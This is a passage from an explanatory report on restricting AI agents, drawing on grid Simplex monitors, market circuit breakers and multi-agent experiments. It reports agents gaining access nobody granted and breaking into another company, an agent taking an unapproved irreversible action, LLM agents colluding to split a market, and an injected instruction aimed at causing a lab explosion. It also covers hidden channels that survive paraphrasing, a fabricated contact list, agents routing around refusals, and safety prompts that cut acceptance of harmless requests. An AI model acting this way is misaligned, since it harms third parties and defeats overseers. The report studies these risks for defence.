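The kill switch should therefore stop the agents and transfer control to the backup. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the guarantee in a Simplex system holds only if the backup and the monitor run in every control cycle. If they share a computer with the agents, cutting its power stops them too, so the grid operator should run them on separate hardware. It should also give them separate credentials, because revoking every credential during a group shutdown could otherwise lock out the backup.

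Some protective devices have to act faster than a person or a language model can. Hatami and colleagues give the example of a grid protection relay that works in cycles of 4 milliseconds. One method of detecting faked signals needs 15 to 20 seconds of data, or at least 3,750 cycles. The relay therefore has to act on its own by a fixed rule, and the operator can use the slower method elsewhere, such as to check an engineer's voice command.

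People are a less dependable backup than the guidance might suggest. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report by the OT Cyber Coalition, cites this figure, according to *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026). The figure covers manual operation, which is harder than operating without AI, but it suggests that conventional automation should be the main fallback. CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually, so the operator would have to keep practising.

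### What carries over to language-model agents

A language-model agent can replace the high-performance controller without changing the theory. The schedulers and the switching agent are good candidates for this arrangement because meters can measure the flow on each line, engineers know the limits, and a conventional program can take over. However, Hobbs and colleagues intend run-time assurance to add to confidence in the main controller, not to replace that confidence.

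Other tasks are a poorer fit:

| Task | What a monitor could measure | How a backup could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Shift load between regions | The flow on each affected line | Turn down a generator |
| Edit a maintenance schedule | Whether dates clash, but not whether the work is sensible | Restore the last approved version, if no crew has acted on the new one |
| Email a report to a supplier | The recipient and the size of the file, but not everything the text reveals | It could not, once the supplier has read it |
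| Advise an engineer in free text | Very little | The engineer could ignore the advice |

For most tasks in ordinary language, nobody can calculate a margin like the 6 MW one. A monitor can't measure how far a maintenance plan is from being dangerous. ACSC and its partners acknowledge that "blurred thresholds for decision-making" make agents hard to monitor. The operator could ask another language model to judge each plan, but that model would be as hard to verify as the agent it was checking.

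A single action can also make recovery impossible. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the centre's parent agency, issued a notice about an AI agent that had removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they wanted. The user had not explicitly approved this and the agent could not reverse it, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*. A rule against changing other customers' bookings would have prevented the removal, whereas a monitor that waited to see the result would have had no fallback that could undo it.

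Even on the grid, the monitor needs measurements that the agents can't alter. If it calculated the flow from a forecaster's figures instead of the meter's, a bad forecast could lead it to approve an overload. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the method from control to perception, pairing machine learning with a separate safety component for interpreting the surroundings. No comparably simple and verified method exists for interpreting a crew's written report.

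The theory also assumes that the main controller acts only through commands the monitor can intercept. OpenAI's agents broke that assumption in July when they obtained access nobody had given them. If a scheduler found a way to raise the 100 MW limit in the monitor's settings, it could overload the line without the monitor blocking it, so the settings should be kept in a zone the schedulers cannot reach.

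Finally, someone has to design the switching rule for each use, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out. That work is reasonable for a power line that will be in service for decades, but much less so for a general-purpose agent that gets a new task every hour. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggests that defenders of computer networks start by automating the lowest-risk actions, which often means letting an agent advise a person. Its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, says that proving such actions are low-risk still needs research, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Even advice can cause harm, for example when a scheduler acts on a wrong demand forecast.

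## What do financial markets show about limits on automated traders?

The automated traders on an exchange belong to competing firms that have no authority over each other, whereas a power grid or an aircraft usually has one operator who can set rules for every controller. US stock exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Markets are therefore probably the longest-running case of automated agents with different owners acting under imposed limits. Most of these agents are conventional programs rather than language models, and they affect each other mainly through orders and prices.

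### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then rebounded (CFTC and SEC, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, 2010). A large investor was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart*, a 2010 statement by Chilton, a US futures regulator.

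WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the investor's program sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If alarm then raised the volume to 40,000, it would sell 3,600, even if most of that volume came from other traders trying to exit the market. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m., according to the official report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

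The program had no minimum selling price. Other firms had safety limits that led them to withdraw from the market, WatersTechnology reports. This precaution made sense for each firm, but the withdrawals left fewer buyers.

A five-second pause in trading halted the fall in the futures. In testimony to the US Senate for CME, which runs the futures exchange, Duffy (2010) explained that CME's system stopped trading automatically after the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. Prices stabilised when trading resumed.

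The pause did not cover shares, and some of them traded for as little as one penny that day. The market-wide halt never took effect, because it required a 10% fall in the Dow and the index fell only about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered it, since the rules at the time did not allow a halt at that level after 2:30 p.m.

Two years later, the brokerage Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent orders to exchanges. Staff had installed new code incorrectly, which activated an old function that nobody was supposed to use. The program no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013) found that it sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

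Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the program with customers' orders. Even a crude check would have detected the difference between 212 customer orders and the several million the program sent. Knight's limits on total financial exposure could not block orders, and nobody had linked them to the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but it was not designed as an alarm and nobody acted on the emails.

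### Four kinds of limit

Regulators and exchanges now use several limits, which different organisations operate:

| Limit | What triggers it | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | An order exceeds a credit, price or size limit, or looks like a duplicate | The broker |
| Kill function | Someone decides that orders must be cancelled | The trading firm, with a separate one at the exchange |
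| Price band | A share's price reaches the edge of a permitted range | The exchanges, under a common plan |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below its previous close | The exchanges, using a shared data feed |

In the US, SEC Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to check orders before they trade and reject any that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The thresholds apply in aggregate to each customer and to the broker as a whole, so a customer can't escape them by splitting a large order into small ones. The broker chooses the thresholds and must keep the financial checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so customers who trade through it can't loosen them. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

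The rule already applied when Knight failed, and Knight was the first firm the SEC charged under it. In its review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the program itself malfunctioned.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) similarly requires firms that let clients trade under their identity to be able to monitor those clients' orders and to block or cancel them automatically.

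The same regulation requires the kill function. Under its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue where it trades. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. In *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU markets regulator ESMA calls this function essential for managing risk and protecting the market.

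The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to have their own kill function. They can use it if, for example, a member is technically unable to delete its orders or the order book contains erroneous duplicates. This second layer is useful because it does not depend on the faulty firm's systems. But neither the firm's kill function nor the exchange's reverses a trade. If Knight had used one after 45 minutes, it would have cancelled its waiting orders but still held the several billion dollars of positions it had already acquired.

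After the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced trading pauses for individual shares and later replaced them with price bands. A share may trade only within a range around its recent price, and the exchange pauses trading in it if the price stays at the edge of that range. Price bands would have prevented most of the one-penny trades in the crash, whatever the wider market was doing.

Market-wide halts use a single number for everything. If the S&P 500 closed at 5,000 yesterday, the thresholds today are:

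- 4,650 (a 7% fall), which stops trading for 15 minutes;
- 4,350 (13%), which stops it for another 15 minutes;
- 4,000 (20%), which ends trading for the day.

The first two levels of the US market-wide circuit breaker can each halt trading only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. The index provider recalculates the S&P 500 every second, and a central data processor compares it with the thresholds and sends the exchanges an alert when the index crosses one. In March 2020, this system promptly halted trading in more than 9,000 shares and similar securities. CME did not receive the automatic message, so its staff halted the related futures by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that this took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts. AI agents that deal with several organisations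 at once could exploit a similar delay.

### Do trading halts calm a market?

The US halts took effect four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. On 16 March the index crossed the 7% threshold one second after the market opened. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, also reports that selling pressure eased after the halts.

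In both cases, the exchanges were judging their own rules. Nobody can know what would have happened on those four days without a halt, and volatility often subsides after a sudden drop anyway. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey) reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, sees "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" in the March data and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

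China had a much worse experience with market-wide halts, which it introduced on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move halted it for the rest of the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that on 4 January, the first day of trading, the 5% halt began at 1:12 p.m. and the market closed for the day less than seven minutes after it reopened. On 7 January, the first halt began at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed.

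China suspended the circuit-breaker rule from the next day. By then, share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), the Chinese regulator said the trading halts were not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed prices' adjustment to new information.

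The US had already made much the same mistake in October 1997, when its first halt came at a fall of about 4.5%. After trading resumed, the Dow dropped another 200 points and hit a second threshold at about 7%, which closed the market for the day. The consensus afterwards was that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that this may have added to the selling. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, while the first two US thresholds are now six points apart.

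Investors may rush to sell before a trading halt, which economists call the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which this happens without any panic. A halt leaves investors stuck with their shares when the news may be getting worse, so some sell before it starts. The price has to fall far enough to attract new buyers, which brings the market closer to the threshold for a halt and gives the remaining investors more reason to sell. In E-mini data from 2013 to 2020, volatility rose faster and faster as the market approached the threshold, as the model predicts.

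A market close to its threshold has usually just received very bad news, which would make prices more volatile even without a halt, so this evidence is hard to interpret. Jian and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the halt rule from that of the news by comparing the four trading days when China's rule was in force with the last ten trading days before it. Under the rule, as a halt approached, the general trend and ordinary volatility stayed much the same, but sudden price jumps became more likely. In the earlier period, they found no significant link between such jumps and how close the market was to where the threshold would have been. The result supports the magnet effect, though four trading days is a very small sample.

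Market-wide halts may also interact with price limits on single shares. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that hit their upper price limits during the Chinese collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits on prices was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of triggering a halt.

Evidence from the US exchanges points the other way. On 11 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching the 7% threshold. On the four days with halts, it fell further after reopening, to between 8.0% and 12.2% below the previous close, but never reached the 13% threshold. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group therefore sees no evidence that either threshold attracts the market. WFE finds that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. These observations are also few,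 and none are near the 20% threshold, which traders have most reason to fear because reaching it would close the market for the day.

Research on earlier halts and price limits is just as divided, so the strength of the magnet effect is uncertain. The evidence better supports avoiding low thresholds in a volatile market. Chen also advises regulators to look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. CME's five-second pause came closer to this because it responded to a collapse within half a second rather than to the total fall over the day.

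The same problem could arise on the grid. Suppose the operator halts all switching requests when a line reaches 95 MW, and the schedulers have learned this. At 93 MW, each scheduler has a reason to send its requests before the halt, and together those requests may push the line to 95 MW. A limit that agents can predict may therefore change what they do before it applies. The operator could test for this by comparing how many requests the schedulers send at 93 MW with and without the halt rule in place.

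### A written ban and an enforced one

Preventing collusion is harder than stopping a faulty program, because each order colluding traders place can be valid on its own. In earlier experiments, simple pricing programs and GPT-4 agents learned to keep prices high. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules could prevent a related form of collusion, in which two firms divide a market between them.

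They based their simulation on one by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which two language-model agents each ran a firm and decided every round how much of two products to make. The agents could see past results and keep notes, but they could not send each other messages. The price of a product depended on Q, the total amount of it that both firms made:

price = 100 − Q/2

Each of the two firms can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. If both firms compete, the cheaper producer of each product makes about 47 units and its rival about 27. The price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. The price rises to 70, buyers get fewer goods, and each firm earns 1,800 a round.

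According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, Lin and colleagues found this kind of division in all ten runs they reported with such costs. However, the agents often produced more than the most profitable amount, settling on about 80 units to 5. At those quantities the price would be 57.50, below the competitive price. The experiments therefore measure whether the firms divide the market, which doesn't always mean buyers pay more.

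Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with each other. They ran each of three conditions 90 times. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their prompts included a ban on collusion and market division.

In the third, conventional software watched for concentration, specialisation and suspiciously similar moves. It gave a warning first, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. Firms that improved could earn credits that reduced their penalties. The percentages of runs that ended in market division were:

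| Condition | Severe | Strong or severe |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Enforced penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban had little effect on average, and the division got worse with two GPT-5 Mini agents. Enforcement reduced the division in all six pairings. Mixing models from different companies did not reliably reduce it. This counts somewhat against Drexler's idea that variety makes collusion harder, though he had far more than two agents in mind.

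Penalties should deter collusion if

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding,

where p is the chance of detection and S is what the penalty costs the firm. In the example above, the extra profit is 1,800 − 1,444 = 356 a round. If p is one half, a 35% fine costs 630, so the expected loss is 315 and collusion still pays. A 75% fine costs 1,350, and the expected loss of 675 is enough to make collusion unprofitable.

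The software kept intervening to hold division down. It imposed 427 fines and took some kind of action in 81 of the 90 runs. If it had really deterred the agents, it would rarely have needed to fine them.

The comparison favours enforcement in other ways too. The software used concentration and specialisation to decide whom to penalise, and the researchers scored the results on the same two measures. Agents may partly have learned to stay below the software's thresholds. Penalised agents also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover. No group received these notices without fines, so some of the improvement might have come from the notices. The researchers had also tuned the penalties in pilot runs of the same market before the main tests.

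Real markets would be harder to police. In the example, each product's cheaper producer makes 64% of it even when the two firms compete fairly, so concentration alone does not prove collusion. The researchers could calculate the competitive result because they had set the firms' costs, but a regulator would have to estimate the costs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite a study by Agrawal and colleagues (2025) that found similar risks of coordination among language-model agents in auctions.

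### Why limits can be enforced on an exchange

Every order on an exchange comes through a member that the exchange has admitted and a regulator can punish. EU firms must also be able to trace each order to an algorithm and a person or desk. Agents on the open internet can act without going through any such member. After Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, OpenAI needed several days to trace the break-in to its own agents.

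Orders also have to pass through an exchange, so software there can block or cancel them. The grid operator has a similar checkpoint if every switching request goes through one gateway. There is no such checkpoint for agents that send emails or edit files across many companies. Even in financial markets, controls are harder to apply across separate exchanges, as CME's one-minute delay showed.

Orders use a common format as well. Each one specifies a share, a quantity, whether the trader is buying or selling, and usually a price. A simple program can therefore add up thousands of orders and compare the total with a limit, which it can't do with maintenance reports.

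Prices give regulators a shared way to measure trouble in financial markets, as meters do on a power line, but most tasks carried out in ordinary language have no such measure.

A market can also stop much more safely than a power grid can, and exchanges can cancel some trades afterwards. In March 2020, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through after trading halts began.

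Knight bore much of the cost of its own mistake. It lost nearly 40 times the $12 million penalty, so other trading firms had a strong reason to improve their controls whatever the regulator did. An AI developer whose agents break into another company's systems may bear much less of the damage.

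## What do restrictions cost in usefulness?

A trading halt costs an exchange 15 minutes of business, which is easy to count. Restrictions on AI agents have at least five kinds of cost, and some are much harder to measure:

- Failed tasks: agents cannot finish some legitimate work, as happened to the groups of agents under CaMeL.
- Delay: the drug-assessment agents, for example, took longer when software enforced their access rules.
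- Computing expense: monitoring such as OpenAI's uses extra computing power.
- Human approvals: somebody has to read each request and decide.
- Lost cooperation: agents refuse, or have no way to send, messages that would have helped.

An operator can reduce the number of failed tasks by accepting delays and more work for staff. If the harness blocks a scheduler's unusual switching request, the task fails. If it sends the request to an engineer instead, the task may succeed, but it takes longer and takes some of the engineer's attention. A system may therefore have few failed tasks because its staff are handling more requests.

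### Safety and cooperation in a simulated laboratory

Lost cooperation is probably the easiest of these losses to overlook. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski et al., 2025) measured it in a simulated chemical laboratory run by seven agents. One agent managed the work and another controlled the laboratory's robot. After the group processed two messages, the researchers sent one of the other five agents, chosen at random, a malicious instruction intended to make the group cause an explosion. A run counted as safe if no agent ordered the robot to carry out the dangerous reaction.

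The researchers tested two kinds of defence. The first was a safety instruction in every agent's prompt. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to stop malicious instructions from spreading.

The other was memory seeding, which the researchers call vaccination. They gave each agent an invented first memory of refusing a malicious request. In the active version, the agent also remembered warning its colleagues. The invented requests had nothing to do with explosions. One asked the agent to send the laboratory's microscope to an outside address.

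A separate experiment tested whether the defences made agents less cooperative. The researchers took 30 agents from undefended runs, each with a history of seven messages, and gave them six harmless but unusual instructions under each defence.

| Defence | Runs that stayed safe | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
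| Passive memory seeding | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active memory seeding | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Each safety figure comes from 180 runs, 36 on each of five OpenAI models. The acceptance figures should come from 900 trials each, or 4,500 in all, but the paper reports a total of 5,400 and mentions a sixth model without listing results for it.

Active memory seeding reduced the number of explosions from 42 to 18, and active instructions reduced it to 22. A difference of four runs in 180 could easily be chance. The difference in cooperation is much clearer, since instructions lowered acceptance by 26 to 35 percentage points and memory seeding did not lower it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that defences against spreading instructions can impair collaboration, though only the safety instructions did so here.

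The averages don't show how widely the results varied between models. With active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had no explosions, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. Passive memory seeding also prevented every explosion on that model and left acceptance at 91.7%. On GPT-4o mini, however, half the runs ended in an explosion with or without passive seeding. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, explosions were more common with safety instructions than without them. An operator who changes models would have to test the defence again.

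These models are all old now. Peigné and colleagues also used only 12 malicious prompts, one laboratory and fairly simple attacks. They acknowledge that accepting odd requests is an imperfect measure of collaboration. In a control room, an agent that questions an odd request may be doing its job well.

With active memory seeding, one run in ten still ended in an explosion. Separate software that screened commands before they reached the robot could have refused the dangerous mixture, if it recognised it, without making the agents more suspicious of each other. Restricting an action may therefore reduce cooperation less than a general warning about messages does.

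### Rewriting every message

Restrictions on messages can be expensive even when they leave the apparent meaning alone. One proposed defence against hidden communication is to paraphrase everything agents send each other, in the hope of destroying any information concealed in the wording. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report a test of this in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. The agents attempted five small programs, such as a maze generator and a poker game, ten times each:

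| Treatment of messages | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| Paraphrased without context | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| Paraphrased with context | 3 | 14 | 33 |

Taking the context into account did not help, and hidden channels remained under both methods. Paraphrasing changes a message's words but keeps most of its meaning, so agents can still hide information in their choice of what to say.

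The size of the loss is uncertain because each program had only ten attempts. At least half the lost successes came from one drawing program, which went from seven successes to none or one. Software may also be an unusually hard test, because changing a single name can stop a program from working. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that a restriction damages hidden communication as much as it damages useful communication.

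### When one protection weakens another

Some restrictions make other safeguards less useful. If a power grid operator encrypts every message between its agents, an intruder on the network cannot read its maintenance plans, but a monitor on the same network cannot read the messages either. The operator can decrypt messages at a gateway and inspect them there, but an intruder who breaks into the gateway could then read them all, so it needs stronger protection than the agents do.

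Digital identities create a similar problem. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents with access to the keys that prove their identity could also use them to protect hidden messages from impostors and interference. This is another reason to keep private keys in the harness, but doing so removes only one route to secret communication. Researchers have recently described a way for agents to covertly establish a shared secret without an existing system of keys.

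Monitoring can conflict with privacy. To detect a malicious instruction stored in an agent's memory, a monitor has to read that memory, which may also contain customers' data or details of an engineer's medical appointment. Detailed records of which message led to which action can take up a lot of storage, even for one system. Deleting them early saves space and protects privacy, but investigators may need them months later.

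Isolation can interfere with active memory seeding, the laboratory's most successful defence. This defence encourages agents to warn each other, but a protocol that lets forecasters send only forecasts would block those warnings. If the warnings went to an engineer instead, the operator would have to consider how many the engineer could read.

### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve risky actions can avoid blocking useful work, but people may stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned on "YOLO mode", which lets an agent act without asking, because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

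Thirty-one reports involved prompts that told the user too little, and some reports fell into both groups. For example, a request to run an installation script may look routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. These figures don't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or tiredness rather than trust, which is a problem for any system that learns from past approvals what to allow. Refusing a request may not stop an agent either, because agents typically look for another way to complete the task.

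The evidence on how attention changes is less settled. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests, only as a hypothesis, that developers review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted agents more often. Some of these users may be supervising differently, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already done something that can't be undone.

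*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Take an illustration with invented figures. The grid's agents make 300 requests a day, a few of them dangerous. If an engineer reviews all 300, tiredness means that the engineer catches only 30% of the dangerous ones. Suppose instead that software selects the 20 riskiest requests, which include 80% of the dangerous ones, and a fresh engineer catches 90% of those. The share caught is now

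0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

The result depends on how well the software selects requests and how quickly engineers tire. The operator could measure fatigue by occasionally adding a harmless test request that the engineer should refuse.

Developers already have several ways to ask people for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that ask a person to approve a whole plan, or that ask only when an agent tries to act outside its sandbox. On the grid, an engineer could approve the day's switching plan in the morning, and the harness could ask again only if a scheduler departed from it. In this case a tighter sandbox makes the agents more useful, because people can safely let them work unsupervised inside it.

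### What is a restriction worth?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a restriction costs $300,000 a year in lost work, computing and staff time, and reduces the yearly chance of a serious failure from 1% to 0.25%. The expected saving is

(0.01 − 0.0025) × cost of a failure.

The restriction breaks even when a failure costs $40 million. If a failure costs only $100,000, the restriction saves an expected $750 a year and is a waste of money. At $200 million per failure, it saves an expected $1.5 million a year, five times its own cost.

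In practice, the operator would not know the probabilities. If the chance of failure were 1% each year, it would have a 74% chance of going 30 years without one, and if the chance were 0.25%, that would rise to 93%. Thirty years without a failure would therefore be only weak evidence of which figure was right, and no AI agent has a record close to that.

The answer depends heavily on the guessed chance of failure without the restriction. If a failure still costs $200 million and the restriction always removes three-quarters of the risk, a 0.1% chance gives an expected saving of $150,000, and the restriction isn't worth its cost. A 5% chance gives an expected saving of $7.5 million.

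The restriction may also create risks. If fixed fields block a warning about a transformer, and this adds half a percentage point to the chance of failure, the expected saving drops from $1.5 million to $500,000.

The calculation can mislead even when the probabilities are right, because the operator may not bear the whole loss. If it would pay only $20 million of the $200 million, and customers and neighbouring companies the rest, its own expected saving is $150,000. That is less than the restriction costs, so the operator would reject it even though it leaves everyone together $1.2 million better off each year. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues expect too little investment in the security of multi-agent systems for this reason. Bankruptcy has a similar effect, since a company worth $50 million loses $50 million whether the damage is $60 million or $6 billion.

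### Free-form agents or fixed fields?

The case for free-form communication is strongest in an emergency, which often involves something the designer of a message format did not expect. A maintenance agent that can ask a question or point out a colleague's mistake may prevent an accident that it could not prevent if its messages were limited to four numbers.

Free text can also help people supervise agents, because agents can use it to explain why they want to do something. The paraphrasing experiment suggests that an operator who restricts communication may lose most of the agents' useful work and still have hidden channels. Staff may also switch off controls that they find too annoying.

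Cooperation also makes harmful coordination easier. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes from the breaches of 2026 that it will be difficult to get agents to cooperate without collusion and conflict. The case for restriction is that fixed limits still protect people when nobody can tell cooperation from harmful coordination in time.

Most of the measured losses also come from varied tasks such as office work and programming, where agents need flexibility. Restricting routine messages such as demand forecasts should reduce usefulness much less, and engineers can receive the few warnings that don't fit the restrictions.

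Free text may not stay readable either. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may drift towards more efficient ways of communicating that people can't follow without special tools. An operator that allowed free text so that its engineers could understand the agents might gradually lose that benefit without any warning.

How much the grid operator would lose depends on how often a message contains something important that no fixed field could hold. It could measure this by letting the agents write freely in a simulation for a few months and checking which remarks improved a decision. If such remarks appeared in 3 messages out of 10,000, engineers could handle the exceptions, but if they appeared in a third of messages, the fixed format would remove much of the reason for using language-model agents.

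## Who can enforce restrictions on AI agents, and where does enforcement fail?

The grid operator can run that simulation and then impose whatever format it likes, because it owns all twelve agents. Once they deal with another company's agents, it can restrict only its own side. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments into three tiers, by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

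| Tier | Who can impose restrictions | What they can impose | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The organisation that deploys every agent | Any limit, message format or shutdown | Agents and helpers missing from its inventory |
| Federated governance | The participants by agreement, or a platform that sets the terms | Common formats, shared logs, joint tests, cooling-off periods | Whatever happens inside another participant's systems |
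| Open environments | Each organisation, for its own agents only | Limits on those agents, and a refusal to deal with unverified ones | Any agent whose owner stays outside the scheme |

An organisation's tier depends on where it deploys an agent, regardless of how capable the agent is. The grid operator would leave singular governance once it let its schedulers trade power with a neighbouring company's agents.

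### One owner for every agent

A single owner has all the authority it needs to enforce restrictions but may be slow to use it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment by the organisation Sage. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one, built on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that found the file then treated it as proof that the list existed.

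The agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it. The operator banned o3 after months of similar fabrications. The ban was a remedy, but it came late and covered only that platform.

Enforcement inside one organisation also fails when its records don't show who is responsible for an agent. For example, one agent may serve several people without logging whose task it is doing. Existing identity standards can solve this problem. Another problem is that helper agents may keep running after their supervisor stops. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each helper an expiry time, so that it stops even if the order to stop never reaches it.

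Suppliers now build agents into ordinary office software, which makes it harder to keep an inventory of the agents in use. A grid operator could have agents on its network that its engineers never chose.

Company risk assessors may currently restrict agents more than any law does. A conventional assessment starts from a full list of what a system might do, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. Many projects therefore never get past the experimental stage, or get approval only after developers narrow what the agent can do.

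### Several organisations under agreed rules

Federated governance needs an agreement on matters such as how members configure their agents, how they settle disputes and who pays for damage. It also needs shared systems that enforce message formats, check identities and keep logs. Members can write the rules together, or a marketplace can set them as a condition of entry. A federation's strongest sanction is usually expulsion, which works only on members that value their membership, as traders on an exchange do.

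Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of what can still go wrong. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, and the agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. Partway through, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in its own system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't cancel the deal on its own and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

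The buyer could have prevented this by making the agent check its authority again just before committing. The marketplace could also have required both agents to confirm the terms in a fixed format, followed by a cooling-off period. These rules slow transactions down, and agents can still misunderstand each other when using a fixed format, for example if two companies use the field "deadline" differently.

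Shared logs are only partly reliable. Each member can sign the record of its own agents' actions, which prevents it from quietly changing the record later, but the record may have been false or incomplete from the start.

Members also need to test their agents together, since no company can inspect another's agents. In 2025, SIPRI found no framework that required or even enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents interact. It proposed neutral sandboxes coordinated by bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Without joint tests, a company can test its agents against imitations of other companies' agents, but the results depend on how well it guesses the real agents' design.

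### Agents on the open internet

On the open internet, an organisation controls its own agents and decides whom they may deal with. Reid and colleagues describe two ways to use that control. The organisation can give an agent few tools and a narrow goal, which suits a customer-service portal, or it can deploy a more capable agent that deals only with agents following the same voluntary standards. They call the second approach polycentric governance because it relies on many independent authorities instead of one.

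Little of the necessary infrastructure exists. The technical standards for digital identity are mature, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted body that issues identities to agents. They compare this to the web before Let's Encrypt, a free service that made encrypted websites nearly universal by issuing certificates automatically. A commercial platform can identify its own agents, but it has little reason to identify agents that people run on their own computers.

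Without reliable identities, an agent with a bad record can return under a new name or pose as many agents at once (a Sybil attack). Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind them, or roughly 88 agents per person. A reputation system that counted endorsements there would be easy to rig.

More of the tools that agents find online show signs of AI authorship. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the share among tools offered through the Model Context Protocol rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If one of these tools secretly collects data, there may be no review board to remove it.

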